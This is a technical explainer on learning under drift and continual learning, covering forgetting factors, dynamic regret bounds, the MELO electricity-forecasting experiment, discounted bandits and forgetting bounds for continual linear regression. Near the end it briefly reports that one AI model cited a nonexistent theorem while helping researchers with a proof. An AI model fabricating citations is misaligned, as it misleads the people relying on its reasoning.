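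For example, Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, forecast French electricity demand for 746 days by combining seven forecasts and a constant, so d = 8. If the best combination moved a total distance of 2, the best memory length would be √(8 · 746/2) ≈ 55 days, or λ ≈ 0.982, ignoring constant factors.

| Memory length h | Relearning, dT/h | Movement, hP | Total |
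|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 298 | 40 | 338 |
| 55 | 109 | 110 | 219 |
| 200 | 30 | 400 | 430 |

The firm usually cannot know P, which it would need to choose h this way. Wang and colleagues therefore combine forecasts made with several memory lengths.

The proof requires bounded errors, so Wang and colleagues assume that the inputs, the outcomes and the learner's coefficients are all bounded. The comparator's coefficients must stay within the same limit as the learner's. Wang and colleagues point out that forgetting alone doesn't keep the learner's coefficients bounded, and estimator wind-up can let one delayed trip make them very inaccurate.

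One solution is to keep the coefficients within a fixed set. *Trading-Off Static and Dynamic Regret in Online Least-Squares and Beyond* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2019) proves a bound of the same form for a family of algorithms that includes recursive least squares with forgetting. Whenever an update would take the coefficients outside the set, these algorithms move them to the nearest point in it, measuring distance with the information matrix. The user must choose a set that contains all the comparators of interest.

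*Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) avoids the assumption by changing the forecast. Its learner adds each input to the information matrix before predicting the outcome. The forecast is then a weighted average of the usual least-squares forecast and a hint, such as the previous outcome, and the weight on the hint is the input's leverage. After 1,000 non-stop trips, the leverage of a trip with one stop is 99.6%, so the firm would forecast almost exactly the hint. This prevents a badly inflated coefficient from ruining the forecast, though here the firm's old estimate was correct and would have given a better forecast. The bound then depends on the distance between the outcomes and the hints instead of on the learner's own errors.

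Jacobsen and Cutkosky also prove a matching lower bound. They measure movement by how much each change of comparator raises its losses on other rounds. If the data and comparators are bounded, this increase is at most proportional to the distance moved. In their hard example, the inputs cycle through the d coordinates and the outcomes have random signs. The learner can't predict the signs, but one set of coefficients fits any d successive outcomes exactly, so the comparator has zero loss while moving only once every d rounds.

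Choosing the memory length from these worst-case guarantees can make it much shorter than a typical environment needs. In the trip-time example, where the average moved by 0.01 minutes per trip, h = √(dT/P) gives a memory length of 10, ignoring constants. The best value was 100 for a random walk and 14 for movement in one direction. The guarantees also depend on what is assumed about the coefficients. Dheeraj Baby and Yu-Xiang Wang, cited by Jacobsen and Cutkosky, showed in 2021 that with bounded coefficients, more elaborate methods achieve regret of order T^(1/3)P^(2/3) for fixed d, up to logarithmic factors. The regret per round is then of order (P/T)^(2/3), the same power of the drift as the mean squared error under steady movement in one direction.

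### The cost of forgetting in a stable world

Berrisch and Ziel (2021) object in *CRPS Learning* that a learner with constant forgetting can't expect to keep its asymptotic guarantees, because exponential weights decay so quickly. In particular, its average regret may no longer vanish as data accumulate, even if the environment never changes.

The objection is correct when λ stays fixed as T grows. Even with P = 0, the least-squares bound contains the term dT/h, which adds a constant d/h per round. The actual excess error also grows linearly. If trip times have a fixed mean and a noise variance of 1, an exponential average with λ = 0.99 has an excess squared error of 1/199, or about 0.005, on every trip. Over a million trips this adds up to about 5,000, compared with about 14 for a plain average. The excess is still only 0.5% of the unavoidable noise, and the firm may accept it in order to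 adapt when a bridge closes.

Forgetting can help when the environment does change. Berrisch and Ziel simulated a slowly drifting quantity and combined two fixed probability forecasts of it, with weights that depended on the forecasts' past performance. Forgetting improved the average score of their best method by 0.8%, from 0.2953 to 0.2930, where lower is better. The gain in that example was about as small as the loss from forgetting in the stable one.

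A learner can keep both properties by letting its memory grow with the length of the run. Yuan and Lamperski set λ = 1 − T^(−β), with β between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, the memory length is 100 for a run of 10,000 rounds and 1,000 for a run of a million. Regret against a fixed comparator is then of order T^(1−β), and dynamic regret is of order T^(1−β) + T^β·P, so the average regret of both kinds vanishes if P grows more slowly than T^(1−β). Yuan and Lamperski require only that P grow more slowly than T, which is not enough unless β is chosen to suit P. If P is known, setting λ to suit it improves the dynamic regret bound to the larger of log T and √(TP).

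Berrisch and Ziel mention another remedy, weights that decay polynomially. For example, the learner could give the i-th most recent observation a weight of 1/√i. The effective sample size is then about 4,000 after 10,000 observations and 280,000 after a million, whereas with λ = 0.99 it never exceeds 199. But one running average isn't enough to maintain these weights, which is a practical reason to prefer exponential forgetting.

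### When the alternatives go unobserved

In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the result of the option it picks. Suppose the firm can send each van over a bridge or through a tunnel, and scores a trip 1 if it is on time and 0 if it is late. While vans use only the bridge, the firm's old data about the tunnel lose weight and no new data replace them. In regression this loss of information causes wind-up, but here it can help by prompting the firm to try the tunnel again.

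Discounted upper-confidence-bound algorithms add a bonus to each option's discounted average score. A common form is √(2 ln(n)/N), where N is the option's discounted count and n is the total of these counts for all options. The learner picks the option with the highest sum of score and bonus. If it ignores an option, that option's N shrinks and its bonus grows until the learner tries it again. A sliding-window version counts only the last W choices.

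If the bridge's on-time rate is 50 percentage points higher, we can estimate how often the firm will use the tunnel by finding the counts at which the two sums are equal.

| Forgetting factor | Share of trips through the tunnel |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13.5% |
| 0.999 | 3.6% |
| 1, after 10,000 trips | 0.6% |

With λ = 0.99, the firm tries the tunnel about once every seven trips, so it would soon notice an improvement. As long as nothing changes, trying the tunnel this often reduces on-time deliveries by an average of 0.07 per trip. Without forgetting, the firm would have used the tunnel only about 62 times in 10,000 trips, and would make roughly another 900 trips before trying it again. Even then, one good result would have little effect on the tunnel's average, which would still include all the earlier results.

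Aurélien Garivier and Éric Moulines showed that this trade-off is unavoidable. If a policy loses only R in a stable world, it can try the worse option only about R times, so it must at some point go about T/R rounds without trying that option. If the option became the best one at the start of that stretch, the policy would lose order T/R before trying it again. A policy with very low regret in a stable world therefore has high regret in some changing one, and no policy can guarantee better than order √T in both. For random rewards with occasional sudden changes, they proved that discounted and sliding-window algorithms have regret of order √(TC), up to logarithmic factors, where C is the number of changes. The learner must know C to choose its memory length.

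Forgetting doesn't help every bandit algorithm equally. In *NCCL-BOT*, Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues (2026) used bandits to choose how graphics processors in a computing cluster exchange data. In one test with 100 decisions, they swapped the best and worst options and compared each algorithm's time with that of always using the best option. Softmax, which picks options at random but favors those with better past results, took 31.6% longer without discounting old data and 6.0% longer with it. An undiscounted upper-confidence-bound algorithm took only 6.6% longer, perhaps because 100 decisions leave little old data to outweigh the new.

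## What if the right memory length is unknown?

The formulas for the best memory length all contain a quantity the learner usually doesn't know, such as the ratio of drift to noise or the path length of a comparator chosen with hindsight. A guess within a factor of two is often good enough, but a much worse one hurts accuracy and is hard to detect from the forecasts. The rate of drift can also change, so a learner that needs a short memory after a bridge closure needs a long one during the quiet year that follows.

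### Running several memory lengths at once

A learner can run several memory lengths in parallel and give more weight to those that have produced good forecasts. Wang and colleagues' method, MELO, does this for French electricity demand. It combines seven forecasts from models trained once on data from 2012 to 2018. MELO runs 16 recursive least squares learners on these forecasts and a constant, 15 with forgetting factors from 0.95 to 0.9998 and one with no forgetting. Each learner finds its own combination of the forecasts, and the constant lets it correct an error that all seven share.

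The 15 memory lengths run from 20 to 5,000 days, and each is about 1.48 times the one before. Any length in that range is therefore within a factor of 1.22 of one on the grid. For a random walk, a mismatch of that size raises the mean squared error by about 2%. The number of learners grows only with the logarithm of the range, so extending the grid to five million days would take 18 more learners.

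MELO's final forecast, ŷ, is a weighted average of 23 candidates: the 16 learners and the seven original forecasts. After each outcome y, a candidate that forecast c adds

2(ŷ − y)(ŷ − c)

to its running score. This amount is positive if the candidate was on the same side of ŷ as the outcome. Candidates with negative scores get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their scores. Suppose a long-memory learner forecasts a trip of 21 minutes, a short-memory learner forecasts 29, and both have a score of 60, so the combined forecast is 25. If the trip takes 30 minutes, the scores change to 20 and 100, and the short-memory learner's weight rises from one half to five sixths.

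This rule has no learning rate to set, and its guarantee has a short proof. Because ŷ is the weighted average of the candidates, the changes in score, weighted by the candidates' current weights, always sum to zero. The sum of the squared positive scores therefore grows each round by at most the sum of the squared changes. If all forecasts and outcomes lie between −B and B, no change exceeds 8B², so after T rounds with N candidates no score exceeds 8B²√(NT). MELO's total squared error exceeds a candidate's by at most that candidate's score.

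Adding the earlier bound for one memory length gives an oracle inequality, which compares the learner with the best choice in hindsight. Up to smaller terms, MELO's total squared error is at most a constant times √(NT) plus the smaller of two totals:

- the squared error of the best original forecast;
- the squared error of any moving combination with path length P, plus the smallest value of C₁dT/h + C₂hP on the grid, where C₁ and C₂ are constants.

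If the ideal memory length lies within the grid's range, the tracking term is of order √(dTP), the same as if the learner had known P. Not knowing P adds the √(NT) term. For the French data, √(NT) is about 131, ignoring constants, compared with a tracking term of 219 in the earlier example where P was 2.

The guarantee is very weak over such a short run once its constant is included. The extra term is 1.4B² per day, while always predicting zero would never give a squared error above B². Wang and colleagues mention a tighter version that depends on the actual losses, but the main evidence for the method is their experiment.

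### The lockdown test

The test covered 746 days from January 2019 to January 2021, including France's first COVID lockdown. MELO received no lockdown dates or policy information. The table gives root-mean-square errors in megawatts.

| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After lockdown (249 days) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the seven original forecasts | 690.5 | 2,452.7 | 907.0 | 1,004.0 |
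| Best single memory length, chosen in hindsight | 657.9 | 1,168.3 | 585.4 | 687.5 |
| Best memory length for each period, chosen in hindsight | 656.2 | 998.8 | 573.6 | 662.8 |
| MELO | 623.1 | 1,086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |

MELO reduced overall error by 34.7% compared with applying the same weighting rule to the original forecasts alone. The reduction was 9.8% before the lockdown, 55.7% during it and 36.1% afterwards. The lockdown covered 7.5% of the days but accounted for 45% of the squared error of the average of the original forecasts, so the overall figure depends heavily on one event.

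Most of the improvement came from recombining the forecasts with some forgetting, and less from mixing memory lengths. The best single setting, a memory length of about 700 days, had an error 31.5% below that of the original forecasts' average. MELO improved on that setting by another 4.6%, without using hindsight to choose a memory length.

The best memory length was about 1,030 days before the lockdown, 44 days during it and 3,370 days afterwards. MELO did slightly better overall than a forecaster who switched between these three lengths at exactly the right moments, because it could also use the original forecasts in quiet periods. During the lockdown, MELO's error was 8.7% higher than with the 44-day memory.

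Wang and colleagues also tried three Kalman filters that estimate their own drift rate, again combined with the original forecasts. The filters' overall errors ranged from 680.5 to 722.8. On two other datasets, MELO improved the forecasts by less than 0.5%. The original models made nearly the same errors on those datasets, so recombining them could achieve little.

### Growing a window until the data disagree

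A learner can also keep a single window and choose its length from the data. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) starts with a window containing only the latest observation. S(r), an upper bound on the statistical error from using r observations, shrinks roughly like 1/√r. At each stage, the learner compares its estimates from the last r and the last 2r observations. If they differ by at most 4S(r), it doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and uses the last r observations.

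The learner can't measure the drift error directly, because it has only one observation from the current distribution. But doubling the window increases the drift error by at most the distance between the true averages over the two windows, which the learner can estimate. If the estimates pass the test, this distance is at most 4S(r) + S(r) + S(2r), or about 5.7S(r). The proof uses a deliberately inflated error bound of 21S(r) plus the drift error. Doubling the window reduces the 21S(r) term by about 6.1S(r), which is more than the drift error can increase.

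If the estimates fail the test, the true averages differ by more than 2S(r). The distribution must then have been more than S(r) away from the current one at some point in the last 2r steps, so a longer window can't guarantee a much smaller error.

With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the smallest value, over all window lengths r, of

√(K/r) + Δᵣ + √(log log r/r).

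Here K is the VC dimension of the classification rules, or the number of outcomes when the learner estimates a distribution. Δᵣ is the largest distance between the current distribution and any other in the last r steps. If the learner knew Δᵣ in advance, only the first two terms would remain. The third term comes from not knowing Δᵣ, and it grows very slowly relative to the first. When r is a million, log log r is only about 2.6.

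The constant factor is a bigger concern, because the proof allows an error of about 30 times the best window's bound. The test can also be slow. Suppose 1,000 deliveries arrive on time and then every delivery is late, and the firm sets S(r) = 1/√r, which is optimistic for a reliable guarantee. The test first fails at the 91st late delivery, when 71% of the last 128 deliveries were late but only 36% of the last 256. The window then shrinks from 1,024 deliveries to 128, and the estimated on-time rate drops from 91% to 29%. The tempered learner with λ = 0.9 needed seven late deliveries to fall below one half. With a lower threshold, the test would react sooner, but the proof would no longer apply.

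For classification, the learner must find the rule whose error rate differs most between the two halves of the longer window. It can do this by flipping the labels in the newer half and training one classifier on both halves. The better the classifier fits, the larger the difference in error rates. This training problem is hard to solve exactly for many kinds of rule. If the learner can only estimate the difference to within a factor of α, the guarantee weakens by a factor of order α².

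The method also requires K, which a firm might not know if it keeps opening new districts. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes this requirement by estimating the statistical error from the observed shares. If nearly all orders come from a few districts, this estimate is smaller than √(K/r), and the learner can detect drift with fewer observations.

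### One guarantee for every forgetting factor

For a known λ, gradient descent with a suitable constant step size has discounted regret of order DG√h, but that step size depends on λ. *Discounted Online Convex Optimization* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) explains that the usual ways of combining learners don't work when λ is unknown, because they compare all learners by the same measure, while each learner's guarantee is for regret discounted at its own rate.

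Their solution adds learners one at a time, starting with the longest memory and halving it each time. The algorithm keeps a discounted total of how much better the new learner has done than the existing combination, using the new learner's λ. The new learner gets no weight while this total is negative, and its weight then rises with the total, up to a maximum of 1. Measured at the new learner's λ, the new combination does worse than that learner by at most order DG√(h log T). At any larger λ, it does at most slightly worse than the existing combination, so adding short-memory learners does little harm to the guarantees for longer memories.

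The final bound is of order DG√(h log T) for every λ in a continuous interval. Not knowing λ increases the bound by a factor of √log T, which is only about 3 for 10,000 rounds, but the constants are also larger. With h = 1,000, the bound on average weighted regret is 0.86·DG, compared with 0.045·DG for a known λ. Since the losses range from 0 to DG, no learner can have an average regret above DG. The theorem also requires a memory length of at least 32 ln T, or about 295 in this example.

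Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*, cover every λ between 0 and 1 with a simpler argument. Let Rₙ(u) be the ordinary regret against a fixed choice u over the last n rounds. Then

discounted regret = (1 − λ)[R₁(u) + λR₂(u) + … + λᵀ⁻²R_{T−1}(u)] + λᵀ⁻¹R_T(u).

The coefficients sum to 1 and the newest round is in every interval, so its total weight is 1. The round before it is missing only from R₁, so its weight is 1 − (1 − λ) = λ, and the round before that has weight λ² by the same reasoning. The average length of the intervals, weighted by these coefficients, equals the total weight on the past, which is at most h.

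A strongly adaptive learner has regret of at most c√n on every interval of n rounds, for some c that may grow slowly with T. Its discounted regret is therefore at most a weighted average of the values c√n, which is at most c√h because the square root is concave. An existing strongly adaptive method achieves discounted regret of order DG√(h log T) for every λ without any changes, using about log t gradient-descent learners in round t. The same argument works for any weights that never increase with age, including sliding windows and polynomial decay.

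The constants are again large, so for 10,000 rounds the bound for general convex losses is informative only if the weights add up to more than about 6,600. For strongly convex losses, such as the squared error of a single estimate, other methods achieve a bound of order log T · (1 + log h), which grows much more slowly with the memory length.

### Learning the forgetting factor itself

Instead of running many learners, a single learner can adjust its own forgetting factor. Masegosa and colleagues, whose tempering rule raises the last posterior to the power λ, treat λ as another unknown with its own prior. After each batch of data, they compute

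ω = D(new posterior ‖ original prior) − D(new posterior ‖ last posterior) + γ,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and γ is a small constant. The estimate of λ is 1/(1 − e^(−ω)) − 1/ω, which is about 0.1 for ω = −10, 0.5 near zero, and 0.9 for ω = 10. The learner therefore keeps most of its old evidence if the new posterior is much closer to the last one than to the original prior. Since the new posterior also depends on λ, the learner updates the two in turn until they settle.

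In a simulation with 100 yes-or-no observations per step, the true probability of a yes jumped from 0.2 to 0.5 after 30 steps and to 0.8 after 60. The estimated λ dropped at both jumps, and the learner's estimate followed the true probability almost exactly. Masegosa and colleagues then compared methods on three real datasets, scoring each method by the log-likelihood of held-out data (higher is better).

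| Data | No forgetting | Fixed λ = 0.9 | Fixed λ = 0.99 | One learned λ | A learned λ for each parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity market | −44.91 | −43.92 | −44.80 | −40.06 | −40.03 |
| GPS tracks | −1.93 | −1.89 | −1.92 | −1.86 | −1.74 |
| Bank customers | −19.84 | −19.05 | −19.78 | −19.83 | −19.40 |

In the GPS data, some parameters changed constantly while others were stable, so separate forgetting factors helped. With only one factor, the learner modeled no drift after the first step. For the bank customers, where drift was mild and steady after the first few months, a fixed λ of 0.9 did best. But a fixed λ of 0.99 did worse than the separate learned factors, so the advantage of a fixed λ depended on choosing the right value.

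Mohseni and Bernstein, in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Rate Forgetting Based on the F-Test*, forget only when recent forecast errors are unusually large. In their experiments, they divide the variance of the last 11 errors by that of the last 81. The F-test, a standard test for comparing variances, gives the ratio c that chance would exceed only 0.1% of the time, here about 3.4. If the observed ratio F is below c, then λ = 1. Otherwise

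λ = 1/(1 + √F − √c).

A ratio of 6, for example, gives λ ≈ 0.6. The 0.1% is approximate because the two windows overlap, and the test is also sensitive to noise that isn't normally distributed.

They simulated a weight on a spring whose stiffness and damping changed abruptly at step 100. Without measurement noise, the F-test learner found the new coefficients within 20 steps in all 1,000 simulations, while a learner with a fixed λ of 0.99 had still not converged at step 200. When the input stopped, the F-test learner avoided wind-up because its errors were too small to trigger forgetting. An older rule, which forgets whenever the ratio exceeds 1, converged eight steps sooner in one noisy run, but in 26% of its simulations it was forgetting at step 80, before the stiffness and damping changed.

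The F-test rule handles gradual drift poorly. If the firm kept a plain average of the trip-time random walk for 10,000 trips, the average's squared lag would be about 0.33, more than 30 times the best achievable error. But the lag would barely change over the last 81 trips, so the variance ratio would stay near 1 and the rule would leave λ at 1, apart from false alarms.

### Choosing between the methods

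| Method | Computation and storage | Main assumptions | Abrupt change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several memory lengths (MELO) | One recursion per memory length; no stored history | Bounded data and coefficients | Fast once weight moves to short memories | Close to the best length on the grid |
| Growing window | Full history; about log₂T comparisons per estimate | Independent observations; a known or estimable limit on statistical error | Drops old data at once, but may need many observations first | Close to the best window, up to a constant |
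| Uniform discounted regret | About log T gradient-descent learners | Convex losses with bounded gradients; no assumptions about the data source | Covers recent intervals, but with large constants | Same guarantee |
| Learned λ with a prior | Several passes over each batch | A suitable probability model | Strong in simulation | A well-chosen fixed λ can do better |
| F-test | One recursion and the last 81 errors | Roughly normal noise | Fast | May miss the drift |

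MELO has the best practical evidence for a forecaster who has several imperfect models and doesn't know how fast conditions will change, though its large gain comes from a single dataset. The F-test needs less computation and suits a machine that is stable between sudden faults. The growing window and the uniform regret bounds are useful mainly for showing that a method that doesn't know the drift can keep the error's growth rate within a logarithmic factor of what it would be if the drift were known.

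Knowing the drift exactly would not remove the trade-off between noise and outdated data. Mazzetto notes that the lower bound, of order √(K/r) + Δᵣ at the best memory length r, also applies to adaptive algorithms. Adaptation can only reduce the additional error from choosing the wrong memory length.

A learner also needs time to distinguish a change from bad luck. If 10% of deliveries are normally late, three in a row will be late by chance about once every 1,100 deliveries. At 100 deliveries a day, a firm that shortens its memory after three late deliveries in a row will shorten it needlessly about every 11 days. Waiting for a fourth makes these false alarms rarer, about one every 111 days, but delays the response to every real closure.

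All these methods also favor recent data. When they estimate a simple average, they never give an older observation more weight than a newer one. So, like a changepoint learner, they must relearn the old trip time when a bridge reopens. MELO is a partial exception, because it can return to its original forecasting models, which stay fixed.

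## How much is lost when tasks are learned one after another?

Tracking error and regret don't include losses on old tasks that never return, but in continual learning those losses matter. The pedestrian detector's old answers all stay correct, so its losses on old tasks are purely a side effect of training.

Evron and colleagues calculate how large this side effect can be in linear regression. Their learner predicts with a weighted sum of d input features. It starts each task with the weights it learned on the previous one, trains until it fits the new task exactly, and keeps no old data. Each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so many weight vectors fit it. The key assumption is that at least one weight vector fits all the tasks. Evron and colleagues scale the data so that the smallest such vector, w*, has length at most 1 and the squared error on a task never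 exceeds 1. Forgetting, the average squared error on the tasks visited so far, then lies between 0 and 1.

### Why each fit is a projection

Let Xₜ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs of the task at visit t, and yₜ the vector of correct answers. The gradient of the squared error is a combination of the rows of Xₜ, so training changes the weights only along the directions of the task's inputs. It ends at the point in the task's solution set that is nearest to the starting weights:

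wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + Xₜ⁺(yₜ − Xₜwₜ₋₁).

Here Xₜ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which converts the errors into the smallest weight change that corrects them. Since yₜ = Xₜw*, subtracting w* from both sides gives

wₜ − w* = Pₜ(wₜ₋₁ − w*), where Pₜ = I − Xₜ⁺Xₜ.

The matrix Pₜ is a projection. It removes the part of the weight error that lies along the task's inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. By Pythagoras' theorem,

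‖wₜ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ₋₁ − w*‖² − ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖².

No fit can therefore take the weights further from w*. The learner can still get worse at an old task, because a projection may turn the remaining weight error towards that task's inputs. If the learner starts with all weights at zero, forgetting after k visits is

F(k) = (1/k) Σ ‖Xₜ(wₖ − w*)‖² = (1/k) Σ ‖XₜPₖ…P₁w*‖².

When every task has a single example, this procedure is the Kaczmarz method, which Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations. It takes one equation at a time and moves to the nearest point that solves it. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) mentions that the first medical scanner used it. Most research on the method bounds the distance to the solution, ‖wₖ − w*‖, but forgetting depends only on the remaining errors in the equations.

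### Two tasks at an angle

Suppose the delivery firm predicts delays from two features, rain and traffic, and only traffic matters, so w* = (0, 1). The first task is a rainy trip in normal traffic, with input (1, 0) and no delay. The starting weights of zero already fit it. The second task is a trip with both rain and heavy traffic, with input (0.71, 0.71) and a delay of 0.71. The nearest weights that fit it are (0.5, 0.5), which give rain and traffic equal influence. With these weights, the predicted delay for the first trip is 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. The error on the second task is zero, so forgetting, averaged over the two tasks, is 1/8.

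In general, let θ be the angle between two inputs of length 1. After the first task, the remaining weight error is perpendicular to the first input and has length at most 1. The second fit shortens it to cos θ and turns it by θ, so a fraction sin θ of it now lies along the first input. Worst-case forgetting is therefore

F(2) = ½ sin²θ cos²θ.

This is zero for identical tasks, because the second fit changes nothing, and for perpendicular tasks, because the second fit changes only weights that the first task doesn't use. The maximum is 1/8, at 45 degrees. Tasks with several examples have several such angles, called principal angles. Evron and colleagues prove that the learner avoids forgetting for every possible set of answers only if each angle is 0 or 90 degrees. They note that Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in neural networks, which forgot little when tasks were either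 very similar or very different.

If the learner keeps alternating between the two tasks, each further visit shortens the weight error by another factor of cos θ. After an even number of visits k,

F(k) = ½ (cos²θ)^(k−1) sin²θ.

| Angle between tasks | Forgetting after 2 visits | After 10 visits | After 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.0038 | 0.0035 | 0.0018 |
| 20° | 0.052 | 0.019 | below 0.000001 |
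| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| 80° | 0.015 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Similar tasks interfere little at first, but each visit also corrects little of the remaining error, so the interference persists. After k visits, the angle θ between tasks that causes the most forgetting satisfies sin²θ = 1/k. This angle falls from 45 degrees after two visits to 18 after ten and 6 after 100. Forgetting at this angle is about 1/(2e(k − 1)), or 0.0019 after 100 visits.

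The weights may still be far from w* when forgetting is small. At an angle of 1 degree, 97% of the squared distance to w* can remain after 100 visits, but forgetting is at most 0.00015. A bound on forgetting can hold for all pairs of tasks, but no bound on the distance can, because convergence becomes arbitrarily slow as the angle shrinks.

### An order that erases almost everything

When tasks aren't repeated, a bad order can cause almost complete forgetting. Evron and colleagues prove this with the sequence of gradually changing tasks described earlier. A two-feature version shows how it happens. Suppose the first 900 tasks are nearly identical, and the input then turns by 0.9 degrees per task over the next 100, or 90 degrees in total. Each turn shortens the weight error by only about 0.01%, so 98% of its squared length remains at the end. But the weight error has turned 90 degrees too,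 so it points along the inputs of the first 900 tasks, and forgetting is about 0.93.

Forgetting comes closer to 1 in longer sequences. If m of the k tasks make up the turn, the shortening reduces forgetting by about π²/(4m), and the tasks along the way reduce it by about m/(2k). The total reduction is smallest when m is proportional to √k. It is then of order 1/√k, which matches the rate in Evron and colleagues' theorem.

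### Tasks in a fixed cycle

Forgetting does go to zero when a limited set of M tasks repeats in a fixed order, as when a detector trains in the morning, at noon, in the evening and at night. For three or more tasks and more than M cycles, Evron and colleagues prove an upper bound of order

M² · min(1/√k, d/k)

and a lower bound of order M²/k. Mark Kong and colleagues later proved an upper bound of order M³/k, which does not depend on the number of features. With ten tasks, guaranteeing forgetting of at most 0.01 takes about 100 million visits with the 1/√k bound and 100,000 with Kong's, ignoring constants.

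The factor M² arises when neighboring tasks in the cycle are similar. Suppose 128 one-example tasks have inputs spaced evenly over 180 degrees. Neighboring inputs are then only 1.4 degrees apart, and a learner that goes through the tasks in order needs about 1,150 visits to halve its squared distance to w*. In random order, a single visit halves it on average. Evron and colleagues also plot a hard example with 128 tasks, in which random order leads to much less forgetting than cyclic order.

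A cycle can also work better than random order. Yu and Diakonikolas prove that one full cycle multiplies the squared distance by at most S/(S + s). Here S is the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of inputs, and s is the smallest nonzero squared singular value of the matrix of inputs, each scaled to length 1. If the cosine between every pair of 100 tasks is 0.001, then S is 0.005 and s is almost 1, so one cycle removes at least 99.5% of the squared distance. One hundred random visits leave about 37% of it on average, because they miss about 37 of the tasks.

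### Tasks in random order

Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that when a learner draws tasks at random, with repetition, its expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where r is the average number of independent examples per task. Because the bound grows with d, the number of weights, it is of little use for models with far more weights than training examples. It was still unclear whether forgetting itself depends on d.

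Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, removed the dependence by treating training on a task until it fits as one step of stochastic gradient descent. The step is taken on f(w), which is half the squared distance from w to the task's solution set. The gradient of f is w minus the nearest solution, so a step of size 1 lands on that solution, which is also where training on the task ends.

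The average error over a run is easy to bound. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distances that the weights move over all visits sum to at most 1. When the next task is random, the expected squared distance of the next move is at least as large as the expected error on a random task. This error therefore averages at most 1/k over k visits. The same bound holds for a learner that keeps a running average of its weight vectors. It is harder to show that the final weights, which engineers use in practice, are not much worse than average.

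Evron, Levinstein and colleagues proved a bound of order k^(−1/4) for the final weights, and Amit Attia and colleagues improved it to k^(−1/2). *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, April 2026) reached k^(−3/4) and showed that its method could not improve the bound much further. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, June 2026) proved the rate of 1/k. The table shows how many visits each bound requires to guarantee an error of 0.01 in a model with a billion weights, ignoring constants.

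| Date of result | Order of the bound | Visits required |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | d/k | 100 billion |
| 2025 | k^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| 2025 | k^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| April 2026 | k^(−3/4) | 460 |
| June 2026 | 1/k | 100 |

*Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) shows that after k random task visits, no learner can guarantee an expected error over all tasks that shrinks faster than order 1/k. For example, suppose one task in a collection of k is unrelated to the others. After k random visits, a learner has about a 37% chance of never having seen that task. In that case it can only guess the answer, so its expected error over the whole collection can be at least 0.37/k.

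### How deleting one visit proves the 1/k rate

Let D(k) be the expected squared distance to w* after k random visits. The expected error on a random task is at most D(k) − D(k + 1), the expected drop in squared distance at the next visit. Over the first k + 1 visits, these drops average at most 1/(k + 1). The latest drop may be larger than that average, because a visit can turn the weight error towards other tasks' inputs as well as shrink it, so a later drop can exceed an earlier one. If every visit instead multiplied the squared distance by the same number, the drops would get steadily smaller and the latest would be no larger than the average.

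Dereziński and Dong's June proof compares a sequence of k + 1 visits with the same sequence after one visit is deleted. Because the draws are independent, the shortened sequence has the same distribution as k ordinary visits. The drop in expected squared distance from k to k + 1 visits therefore equals the expected difference made by deleting one visit, averaged over the k + 1 possible deletions. The proof shows that these differences sum to at most 3 for any sequence of tasks, so their average is at most 3/(k + 1).

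To bound the sum, let W be the product of all k + 1 projections and let Aₜ be the change in W from deleting visit t. The square of W + Aₜ expands into the square of W, two cross terms and the square of Aₜ. Over all deletions, the squares of the Aₜ sum to at most 1, by a cancellation like the one in Pythagoras' theorem. For the cross terms, the proof replaces each projection P with P + z(I − P), where z is a complex number. At z = 0, the product of these matrices is W and its derivative is the sum of all the Aₜ. When |z| is at most 1, none of the matrices can lengthen a vector, so the product has norm at most 1. By Cauchy's estimate, a standard result in complex analysis, the derivative at z = 0 also has norm at most 1. Each of the two cross terms therefore contributes at most 1 over all deletions, so the sum is at most 3.

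Two AI models produced this proof. Dereziński and Dong first gave the problem to ChatGPT Pro, which worked for 93 minutes and replied that the question appeared to be open. Gemini Deep Think rewrote the problem in terms of the drop and stated the right inequality, but cited a nonexistent theorem to support it. Dereziński and Dong summarized Gemini's idea for ChatGPT, which then proved the inequality. The researchers checked the proof and rewrote it for clarity.

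### Stability and general convex sets

The 1/k rate applies to a randomly drawn task, while forgetting concerns the tasks that shaped the final weights. A stability argument connects the two, and *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, October 2026) uses a version of it.

Suppose the learner had skipped visit t but made all the others. Its final weights would have differed from the actual ones by at most the distance it moved at visit t, because later projections never push two points further apart. For that alternative learner, task t is just another random draw. Half the squared distance from the actual weights to task t's solution set is then at most twice the alternative learner's value, plus the squared distance moved at visit t. The squared moves sum to at most 1, so averaging over all visits gives

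expected forgetting ≤ 2 · (expected error on a random task after k − 1 visits) + 1/k,

where both errors are half the squared distance to a task's solution set. For linear tasks, Schliserman and Koren obtain a bound of 10/k, without any logarithmic factor. Their proof avoids complex analysis.

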